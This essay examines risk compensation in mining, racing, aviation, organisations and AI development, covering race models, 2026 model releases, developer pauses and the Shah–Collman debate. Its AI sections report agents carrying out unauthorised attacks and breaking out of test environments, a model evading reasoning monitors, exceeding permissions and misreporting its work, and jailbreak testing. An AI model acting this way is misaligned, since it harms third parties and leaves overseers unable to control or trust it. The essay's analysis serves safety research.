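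Flying is now close to its limit in Trammell's sense. An airline that ignored safety completely could offer slightly cheaper tickets and skip the safety video, but passengers would gain little else. Racing drivers, by contrast, still hold back because of the danger. Trammell thinks this is a large part of why studies find more compensation in racing than on ordinary roads, and his explanation fits the complete offset in Formula One between 1963 and 1973.

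The later fall in racing deaths fits the model if drivers had less speed left to gain, or if someone else limited their speed. NASCAR has restricted engine power at its fastest tracks since 1988. Rules can set limits in other fields too, and *Safety III* (2026) argues that many of aviation's most effective improvements were social and organisational, not only physical. If so, part of aviation's good record comes from limits that people imposed.

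Trammell's most extreme example is heroin, which people apparently enjoy more than alcohol but use far less, presumably because it is so dangerous. If somebody made it as safe as alcohol, he expects it would eventually kill more people than alcohol does now. Nobody can test this, but the example resembles the case of the miners' lamp.

### What the result depends on

The most important assumptions are that k is positive and that the developer is well below the maximum C. If k is zero, C always equals S, so survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does, which is the complete offset Wilde predicted. If the developer thinks going without the product is worse than the catastrophe, k is negative and safety work raises the chance of survival.

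The model also assumes that safety work helps equally at every level of capability. If safety work (S) doubles, the developer can double capability (C) and be as safe as before. Trammell compares this to a price cut. When carrots get cheaper, a shopper buys more carrots but may not buy more potatoes. Safety work similarly reduces the risk of adding capability, so the developer may add more capability without ending up safer. A ground-proximity warning in an aircraft is different because it doesn't enable the airline to do anything more.

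The exact survival formula matters more than Trammell suggests. He says his results also hold if the chance of survival is S ÷ (C + S), but become more extreme. With k = 1, the developer wants as much capability as possible once S passes 1. If capability is capped at 3, survival drops at that point from 1 to 0.25, then rises with further safety work, reaching 0.57 at S = 4 and 0.91 at S = 30. Survival still follows a U-shape, but more safety work lowers it only as S passes 1.

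Compensation also depends on how effective the developer believes the safety work is. If S rises from 2 to 4 and the developer doesn't notice, C stays at 1 and survival rises to 0.78. This is roughly what happened with steel beams in car doors. If the developer instead thinks the safety work is twice as effective as it is, C is 3 at S = 2 and survival is 0.22. Restraint alone can't explain why the same drivers would respond to anti-lock brakes, which they can feel working, but not to seat belts.

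Two simplifications affect how the model applies to real cases. In the model, the developer responds at once, whereas a mine owner needs years to open a new seam, and survival is higher in the meantime. The developer in the model also bears the full harm of a catastrophe. Mine owners lost money in an explosion while miners lost their lives, so owners had reason to accept more risk than the model implies.

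Trammell thinks safety gains should typically be fully or more than fully offset when k is positive and people are holding back a lot. But he expects most real offsets to be partial, because those conditions often fail and compensation takes time. He takes no firm view on how large the effect is for AI.

### What competition adds

The developer in Trammell's model has no rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an earlier model, by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which several firms race to build a powerful AI. Precautions slow a firm down and so lower its score, and the firm with the highest score wins. Each firm can therefore improve its chances by cutting precautions, which encourages the others to cut theirs.

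An invented example shows how this affects a safety improvement. Two identical firms compete for a prize worth 2. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability, and the chance of survival is e^(−combined capability ÷ S), where S measures safety. Each firm also gets 1 if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins. Each firm does best by choosing a capability of S ÷ 4 when the other does the same. Combined capability is then S ÷ 2, so the chance of survival is 0.61 whatever the value of S.

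Safety work does not improve survival here, because both firms use the whole gain to try to beat each other, and neither becomes more likely to win. A single firm could take the prize with the least capable product and would almost certainly survive, so competition creates both the risk and the complete offset. If neither firm can exceed a capability of 2, survival starts to improve once S passes 8 and reaches 0.78 at S = 16.

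A fuller model by Robert Trager and four colleagues gives a similar result. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses it to explain how a breakthrough that makes AI systems cheaper to align with human values could leave them just as risky several years later. Every firm adopts the breakthrough but also builds riskier systems to keep up with rivals. Safety improvements reliably reduce risk only once firms are so close to the best performance they can achieve that improving it further costs too much.

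Modeling Cooperation therefore accepts the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when firms don't care much about safety, because such firms are already pushing performance as far as they can. Firms that care somewhat are holding back, and a small safety improvement may encourage them to push performance further.

Total risk can also rise above its starting level in this model, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice. It requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. Trammell's basic model makes much the same assumption about safety work, which he considers reasonable in many cases. So whether to expect offsets above 100% depends largely on how many safety measures work equally well on more dangerous products. Miners' lamps mostly did, though they worked less well in strong draughts.

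Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask a related question about the price of computing power, or compute, which firms divide between performance and safety. Performance grows with the compute spent on it, to the power β. The odds of avoiding a disaster grow with the compute spent on safety, to the power α, but shrink with performance, to the power θ. If a firm multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, it multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by

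*c*^(α − θβ)

When α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling all spending, including spending on safety, multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by about 0.84. A firm's chance of avoiding disaster would then fall from 80% to 77%. If θ is 0.5, it would rise from 80% to about 83%. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical competitors, cheaper compute makes disaster more likely exactly when θ is greater than α ÷ β. This shows that a firm can spend more on safety and still become more dangerous, although the result is about cheaper inputs in general, not cheaper safety.

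*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, also reports that subsidising one firm can reduce safety, because a small advantage may lead rivals to cut corners to catch up. But a subsidy large enough to put the others out of contention makes disaster very unlikely, because the leader can win and still afford plenty of safety.

How much rivals cut safety also depends on what they know about each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states cut safety drastically when they learn they are close in capability, and compete less when they learn they are far apart. Overall, openness usually reduces risk, except in races where cutting corners nearly guarantees victory.

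Safety improvements might even start a race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that share the danger of a disaster, and found that the firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high. It seems to follow that a safety improvement could lower the risk enough to allow such a race, though the gain in safety might still be large enough to be worth it.

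Safety gains are not offset if something other than the firm's own choice fixes capability. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models one regulated lab that moves compute from its customers to safety research, so that each new capability arrives on the same date as before. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. These numbers depend on assumed risks, and none of the reduction is offset because the model assumes the lab can't respond by speeding up.

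None of these models is based on measurements of how competing firms behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence, and its main result is in the title. But the races were short, and participants' risks fell only on themselves, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would also hurt everyone else. American nuclear reactors are a partial real-world counterexample, since their everyday safety did not seem to get worse when they moved into competitive markets.

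### What safety scientists knew about organisations

Researchers had written a good deal about risk compensation by organisations long before anyone modelled AI races. An early American report, *Safety and Production*, attributed a rise in the number and severity of industrial accidents to more intense work. The hazard per hour of work had risen, but production per hour had risen much faster, so a factory could be more dangerous for its workers and still have fewer accidents per unit produced.

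*Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (not the Norman Rasmussen who led the 1975 reactor study), is the best-known later account. It describes an organisation as moving within three boundaries. Beyond one it goes bankrupt, beyond another its staff have too much work, and beyond the third it has accidents. Managers push it away from bankruptcy and staff look for easier ways to work, so it drifts towards the accident boundary.

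His example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. One department transferred the ship to a harbour where docking worked differently, while others accepted heavy lorries and too many passengers. Added equipment had already made the ship less stable. Each decision saved time or money, and none of the people making these decisions could see the combined danger.

Backup safeguards make this drift harder to notice, because breaking one has no visible effect while the others still work. Rasmussen therefore expected safeguards to decay wherever pressure to cut costs was strong. Some companies with excellent injury records have indeed had large fatal accidents.

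Drift isn't always risk compensation, since cost pressure can cause it even when nobody has improved safety. But Rasmussen connected the two. He wrote that if engineers widen the margin between normal operation and loss of control, people's natural adaptation "will very likely compensate", and he cited anti-lock brakes and separate cycle paths. Unlike Wilde, he thought people respond to how close they feel to losing control, not to an abstract level of risk.

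This could even make things worse. Suppose a new system lets workers go further before they lose control, but gives them less time to recover when they do. If they adapt until they are as close to the edge as before, accidents become more likely. Rasmussen preferred to make the edge visible and let people practise near it. He thought safety campaigns could also hold back the drift, but only while managers kept them going.

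In *Managing the Risks of Organisational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason discussed trading protection for production. O'Neill summarises part of the argument in *Beyond Ordinary Part 2 Organisational Accidents*. Protection steadily erodes during long periods without a serious accident, because people forget to fear things that rarely happen. Safety margins also shrink if production rises and protection stays the same. Mine owners who trusted the lamp and neglected ventilation were trading protection for production.

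David Woods, who studies how people and machines work together, goes further in his "Law of Stretched Systems", which he describes in Resilience Foundations' *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*. The law holds that organisations use any improvement to do more, or to work faster, until they are at full capacity again. This describes uprated reactors and closely spaced aircraft quite well. But it has some of the same problems as risk homeostasis, because "capacity" is hard to measure and almost any increase in output seems to confirm the law. It also doesn't imply that the whole safety gain disappears, since an organisation can be at full capacity and still have fewer accidents.

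These writers, and Sagan in his 2004 warning about redundancy, considered compensation, so the claim that safety fields mostly ignored it is wrong about researchers who studied organisations. But most of their work appeared after the largest improvements in anaesthesia and many of those in cars and aviation, so it can't have guided those improvements. It also provides no way to calculate an offset before choosing a safety measure. The narrower claim that many practitioners reduced risk without estimating compensation is much better supported.

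Rasmussen's evidence doesn't show how often organisations drift. He relied heavily on investigations of disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. Investigators rarely look as closely at companies that had no accident, so nobody knows how many of those also drifted and how many resisted the pressure. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, but the simulation assumes the same pressures, so it mainly shows that the theory is consistent.

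### Are these cases a fair sample?

Disaster researchers choose failures to study, and people who argue that safety work succeeds tend to choose successes. Suppose engineers in 20 fields each introduce a measure that would halve deaths if nobody changed their behaviour. Changes in behaviour offset 20% of that reduction in ten fields and 120% in the other ten, so deaths fall by 40% in the first group and rise by 10% in the second. Anyone who lists famous safety successes will draw them from the first group and conclude that the offset is usually small.

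Anaesthesia is the usual example of successful safety work in hospitals, but health care as a whole looks much worse. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) describes improvement since the report *To Err Is Human* as "glacially slow" despite much attention and money. It says the rate of harm seems stable while demand for care is growing, so total harm is probably rising.

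Slow progress in hospital safety may have little to do with compensation, since the safety measures may not have worked. Hollnagel and colleagues also point to the growing intensity and complexity of care, which would raise the risk even if hospitals weren't responding to earlier safety gains. But a large offset would produce much the same statistics. Whatever the reason, a field with such slow progress is unlikely to appear on a list of precedents.

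The six cases here are less one-sided than such a list, because they include the miners' lamp and nuclear power. They still leave out activities that people abandoned as too dangerous, and they can't be used to estimate what share of all safety measures backfired. A historian could correct for this by listing every safety measure a field introduced in some period before finding out which ones worked.

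Some of the existing evidence comes from cases that were mostly not picked for their results. American officials evaluated nearly every life-saving car device introduced since about 1960, including ones that disappointed. The researchers who ran the HIV trials and the Munich taxi experiment chose what to test before they knew the result. But most of this evidence is about drivers and patients. Organisations matter more for the AI question, and the evidence on them comes mostly from famous accidents and successes.

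## What AI developers have done when safeguards or warnings changed

In 2026 the leading AI companies released more dangerous models once they judged their safeguards strong enough, and they paused work for days or weeks after serious warnings. We would expect both if developers weigh risk against the benefits of a more capable model. But a company's announcements rarely show what it would have done with weaker safeguards, so nobody can calculate an offset share from them.

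### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a small group of organisations because the model was very good at hacking. It said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone, provided it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June it released two versions of one successor model. Claude Fable 5 is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed, is for vetted users such as cyber defenders.

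Fable's main new safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. An older, less capable model answers the requests they flag. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards in general, and didn't find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were robust enough for a general release, and said it had accepted overly broad ones to release Fable sooner.

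This fits the pattern of risk compensation, because Anthropic responded to better safeguards by giving far more people access to a dangerous model. Whether the safeguards increased absolute risk depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the company does | Serious attacks a year using the model |
|---|---|
| Keeps the model restricted | 1 |
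| Releases it to everyone with new safeguards | 5 |
| Releases it to everyone without them | 50 |

The safeguards led to four extra attacks if the company would otherwise have kept the model restricted, but prevented 45 if it would have released the model anyway. An outsider can't tell from the release alone which case applies.

Anthropic's statement in April suggests that it would have kept the model restricted, at least for a while, though it might have changed its mind if a rival had released something similar. The table also leaves out the attacks that defenders use the model to prevent, much as counts of surgical deaths leave out the patients surgery saves.

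If wide release brings in 1,000 times as many would-be attackers, the safeguards have to stop 99.9% of them to keep the number who succeed from rising. Anthropic also planned to narrow the classifiers over time so that they blocked fewer harmless requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic had adjusted the classifiers by September and released Fable 5.1 to the public while still limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. Narrowing a classifier doesn't reduce safety if it still catches the harmful requests, so this change isn't necessarily further risk compensation.

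### Releasing a model rated Critical

OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, ties the company's precautions to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. A model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out this level for its next model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra.

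OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated the condition that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar decisions about biology in 2025. Anthropic, for example, added protections against biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

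In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests that testers had disguised or reworded to get past its training, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But Astra is also more capable at hacking. If each request that gets through now does more than five times as much damage, expected harm rises even if people make no more attempts. The tests don't measure how much damage a typical request would do, and OpenAI's other safeguards, such as classifiers, may stop some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

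The evidence on how Astra behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises in a simulation where they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute ran separate simulations and found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. The Next Web reported that Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off.

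OpenAI also runs monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can stop it from taking unauthorised actions. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI therefore added more monitoring for a model that is harder to monitor. That difficulty would offset part of the safety gain from the extra monitoring, even if no one at the company became less careful.

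It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have released Astra without the new safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the safeguards were ready, so they probably affected the release date. But OpenAI decides for itself whether they are ready, and the framework's standard, "sufficiently minimize", gives outsiders no number to check, unlike aviation's target level of safety. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning. Since April 2025, the framework has also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

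In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the whole industry make this kind of exchange. It calls for limits on how far AI surpasses people, which can change as confidence in safety techniques grows. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This is deliberate risk compensation, like Europe's decision to fly aircraft closer together once altimeters had improved.

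OpenAI's proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. These problems would make it hard for regulators to enforce a threshold based on perplexity.

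### Pauses after warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The table lists OpenAI's responses to the attack and to later warnings.

| Warning | OpenAI's response | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The July attack | Paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
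| The attack and early test results for Astra | Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| A research model gained limited internet access on 20 September | Stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October, at least for training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in internal tests | Shelved the release planned for October | No new date given at the time |

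OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the July attack, according to Fortune (2026). During the September pause, it blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

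These pauses look like the reverse of risk compensation, since OpenAI did less when the risk seemed higher. But the pauses were partly for repairs. A driver who stops to fix failed brakes hasn't necessarily become more cautious, and OpenAI could hardly keep running its agents in an environment it knew they could escape. The company was also under public scrutiny, so we can't tell how much it was responding to the danger and how much to the threat of regulation or lost customers.

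Monitoring may slow OpenAI down more than the pauses did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that a model uses when it runs. With a fixed amount of computing power, this leaves about 17% less for the work itself. The loss affects only the work that OpenAI monitors, but it lasts as long as the monitoring does, whereas a two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year. Before the July attack, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools.

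OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over its own test results rather than in response to an attack. The model sometimes exceeded its permissions and did not accurately disclose what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint, the model had improved on "laziness", its tendency to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because an agent that misreports its work is a poor product.

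### Anthropic's pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping on its own wouldn't help anyone. The stated reason was competition, not better safeguards, so this isn't risk compensation and is closer to what the race models predict.

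Anthropic still limited or delayed its work several times afterwards. It restricted Mythos Preview in April. In the summer, after finding that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, it stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved staff to security work, though this slows new models only if those people would otherwise have been building them. Later in the year it delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, so we can't count it as a response to a warning.

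Removing the pledge therefore did not end restraint at Anthropic, but it gave the company more freedom to decide when to pause. Critics worried about what Anthropic would do if a rival was close behind and pressing ahead. The summer's pauses are weak evidence about that situation, because OpenAI was slowing down at about the same time.

These responses may not last. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. They base this on the Challenger launch, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but accept that such cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. OpenAI's response to the July attack suggests that a visible failure can interrupt this process. But the attack was only months ago, and Reason describes safety eroding over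 much longer quiet periods.

### An experiment on racing

Companies rarely face the same decision twice at different levels of risk, but participants in an experiment can. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a study that recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished. They played in pairs, as two companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

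The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it. But a winning or tied player could lose all their earnings from the race, and the chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe. If they had played Unsafe in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

People played Unsafe about equally often in the 60% and 90% versions, a comparison the researchers had planned. People's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The game's rules may partly explain this. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins. That move carries a 6.7% chance of losing everything in the 60% version and a 10% chance in the 90% version, which is a small difference when the alternative is half the prize.

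Participants made more Unsafe choices in the 10% version than in the other two. The difference was small to moderate and barely statistically significant. This looks like risk compensation. But the researchers added the 10% version after seeing the earlier results and ran the three versions at different times, so differences between the groups of participants could also explain the result.

The extra risk-taking could not have cancelled much of the gain. If players chose Unsafe half the time in the 60% version, a winner's average chance of losing everything would be 30%. Lowering the maximum to 10% would reduce this to 5% if nobody changed their behaviour, and to 10% if everybody then played Unsafe in every round. Extra risk-taking could therefore offset at most 20% of the reduction here. The rules limit how much risk a player can add, whereas AI companies have no such fixed maximum.

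The rival's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player would play Unsafe. The odds roughly doubled after the rival had played Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, being a step further ahead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. When a player had just played Unsafe and the rival Safe, being further ahead if anything made the player slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

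The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The evidence seems to support copying a rival more than fear of falling behind. If companies behave the same way, a pause by one might make the others more willing to pause, but a study with a £2 prize is weak evidence about companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

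### Do users check agents less as they come to trust them?

People who use AI agents can compensate too, by checking the agents' work less. The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default asks the user's permission before it does anything risky. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

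More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. This could be just as safe for a skilled programmer, or it could mean that more mistakes get far enough to need an interruption. People who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

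When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less is sensible if the agent makes fewer mistakes. To estimate an offset share, we would need to know how many harmful mistakes got past users before and after, which Anthropic didn't report.

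Permission requests may have been a weak safeguard. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of them, and it introduced an "auto mode" in which a classifier makes most of these decisions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. As with Fable, the effect depends on what people would have done otherwise. Auto mode is an improvement for someone who had switched off the requests or approved everything without reading, but may be worse for someone who read each one carefully.

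The same habit could weaken Astra's safeguards. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, its programming agent, it may ask the user to review the action. A user who has seen many false alarms may approve an action that the monitor was right to flag. A company could measure this with a trial like the Munich taxi experiment. It would give a better monitor to a random half of its users and secretly plant harmless mistakes for both groups to catch.

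## Whether the precedents should guide AI safety research

In most of the historical cases, safety work reduced harm by more than changes in behaviour increased it, as Rohin Shah expected in the 2024 exchange. Joe Collman, whose side of the exchange is in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, mostly agreed with Shah about the history but disagreed about how companies and governments would respond to an AI safety method that looks better than it is.

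### The 2024 exchange

Shah and Collman were discussing debate, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. In experiments by zac_kenton, Shah and colleagues, a weaker AI model stood in for the human judge. Collman feared debate would seem reliable before it was, and companies would then take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

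Shah replied that this objection applies to almost any safety work. Some dangers always remain, so a critic can always say that fixing the others will make people overconfident. He thought the argument "Proves Too Much", because it implies that most earlier safety work did harm. He accepted that compensation could make a project harmful, but doubted that the effect was large enough to change which projects researchers should choose.

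This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abandon safety work, but Collman wanted researchers to give risk compensation a lot of weight when choosing *which* safety work to do, rather than abandon it. His main concern was catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system. For moderate disasters caused by misuse, he thought other fields were a much better guide and expected debate to do more good than harm.

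Collman accepted Shah's claim about the history, though aviation, nuclear power and HIV research are exceptions. He then listed ways AI differs from those fields. Shah objected that the list didn't explain why risk compensation should be large. Collman answered that AI safety research could reduce the perceived risk far more than the actual risk.

Suppose a company will release a model only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. The model could fail in a way the company understands (a 4% chance) or in a way nobody has noticed (5%). Research then cuts the understood risk to 1%.

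| | Risk the company sees | Actual risk if it releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 4% | about 9% |
| After the research | 1% | about 6% |

Before the research, the company would have held the model back. Now it releases the model, so the actual risk rises from zero to 6%. But if the company would have ignored its own limit and released the model anyway, the research cuts the risk from 9% to 6%. With these numbers, the research reduces the expected risk only if the chance of a release anyway is above about two thirds. If there were no hidden failure, that chance would only have to be above a quarter. (This treats a model that the company holds back as harmless, although a rival might release a similar one.)

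Shah thought companies would mostly go ahead with AI development even without safety work. He argued that if companies speed up when they perceive less risk, they should slow down when they perceive more. Yet he thought that stopping all work on building safe AI would have very little effect on the pace of development.

Collman agreed that reckless companies wouldn't slow down. But he expected catastrophe unless governments and companies coordinated to restrain them, so he cared most about scenarios where that coordination happened. The people making decisions in those scenarios would be fairly careful but might still be overconfident, and a method like debate could reassure them too much.

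Whether reassuring research lowers the overall risk of catastrophe can depend on how much it lowers the risk when companies race, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 70% chance that companies race ahead whatever researchers do, and a 30% chance that they hold back while the danger looks serious. If they would have held back, reassuring research raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, which adds 3 percentage points to the overall risk. If the research also cuts the risk in a race from 50% to 40%, it removes 7 points, for a net reduction of 4 points. If it cuts the risk in a race only from 95% to 94%, it removes 0.7 points, for a net increase of 2.3 points.

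Shah's view is closer to the cut from 50% to 40%, and Collman's to the cut from 95% to 94%, though neither used these numbers. Shah accepted that a lot of technical work, including debate, would look harmful if catastrophe would happen without a huge amount of coordination. Collman said he would favour most hands-on technical work if there were 25 years to get things right. So they mainly disagreed about how much technical work can achieve in the time available, and data on road deaths can't resolve that disagreement.

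### Compensation or opportunity cost?

Collman counted failing to push for stronger safety measures, or for international coordination, as a risky action that safety work might encourage. Shah called this opportunity cost, because a weak measure reduces the will to adopt a stronger one. He thought that effect was very weak and that Collman shouldn't treat it as risk compensation. Collman replied that some actions are both opportunity cost and risk compensation.

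The distinction matters because most of the historical offset shares leave out opportunity cost. If seat belts had led a government to drop its plans for safer roads, a study of how belted drivers behave wouldn't detect it. Neglected ventilation in mines that used safety lamps is an example of both effects.

According to Shah, the size of the opportunity cost depends on how much people will give up for safety, how much time remains, and whether the stronger measure is feasible. He was fairly optimistic about the first two but pessimistic about feasibility. He put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%, and thought it should probably be below 1%. Collman added a fourth factor, how much safety each measure would provide.

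Suppose a ban would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points, and work on debate lowers the chance of a ban from 5% to 4%. The lower chance of a ban adds 0.4 points of risk, so the work is worthwhile if debate itself cuts the risk by more than that. This supports Shah's position, unless debate achieves almost nothing or makes several useful policies less likely.

Collman also worried that officials who saw many company safety teams working on the same method might conclude that experts consider it adequate, when the researchers only think nothing stronger is likely to happen. He wanted researchers in that position to say so loudly, which would be a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning the method.

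### Is AI different?

Collman worried about compensation by companies and governments, so the evidence on seat belts has little bearing on his argument. But this kind of compensation isn't unique to AI, since it has also occurred in mining, aviation and nuclear power.

He also argued that developers can build AI without understanding it. People tend to assume that someone who has built a thing for years knows how it can fail, but this may be false for AI. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is too new for traditional safety concepts to work. Their examples show that organisations misjudge conventional machines too. In the 1980s, overconfidence in the design of the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, led people to discount incidents that killed and injured patients. Boeing argued that a new subsystem of the 737 MAX was safe because it had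 worked in a military tanker, although the two versions had important differences.

These cases contradict the claim that the problem is new, but they also show why Collman worries about it. Kroll and colleagues add that people often knew about the hazards before major disasters and didn't act on them. If AI follows that pattern, ignored warnings may be a bigger problem than failures nobody has noticed. Anaesthesia is a more encouraging precedent. Anaesthetists made it much safer without fully understanding how their drugs cause unconsciousness, but each mistake harmed only one patient, and they could learn from it.

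The precedents provide almost no evidence about irrecoverable failures, because in every case people survived to count the deaths and change the rules. Nuclear power comes closest, since engineers have to calculate the risk of accidents they rarely see, but even there Three Mile Island led to reforms. Irreversibility doesn't by itself increase risk compensation, and fear of irreversible failure should make developers more careful. Irreversibility still matters because a company that wrongly trusts an AI system might be unable to correct its mistake, whereas a government can change a bad road-safety measure.

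The cases are mixed on whether safety measures lower perceived risk too much. The miners' lamp fits Collman's argument best, because owners relied on a device that could fail in a strong draught. Painted crossings also seem to have made pedestrians feel safer than they were. But drivers didn't notice the steel beams in their doors, and people on PrEP had good reason to trust it. Collman thinks AI research is likely to err towards overconfidence because researchers fix the dangers they can see, which does nothing about the others, but nobody has measured whether AI research errs this way.

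He also pointed out that new AI systems can solve different kinds of problem from earlier ones, so a good record with one generation may be weak evidence about the next. The 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on evidence from a different setting. Regulators of twin-engine airliners were more careful and relaxed their limits in steps. AI companies could do the same only if dangerous abilities emerge gradually enough to test.

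The remaining difference Collman points to is that advanced AI may itself search for ways to achieve goals, possibly including ways around its safeguards. He accepts that pathogens are also poorly understood, but doesn't think an individual pathogen has such a general ability. HIV can become resistant to drugs, but it can't recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. The history of other safety fields therefore offers little guidance on this problem. A system that could hide its failures might lower the perceived risk without lowering the actual risk.

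### Are developers holding back?

Developers can respond to safety work by speeding up only if they were holding back to begin with. In a reply to Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), a reader argued that AI developers weren't holding back much and perhaps never would. If so, safety work simply makes AI safer. Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint at the time, but he expected more once they could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks.

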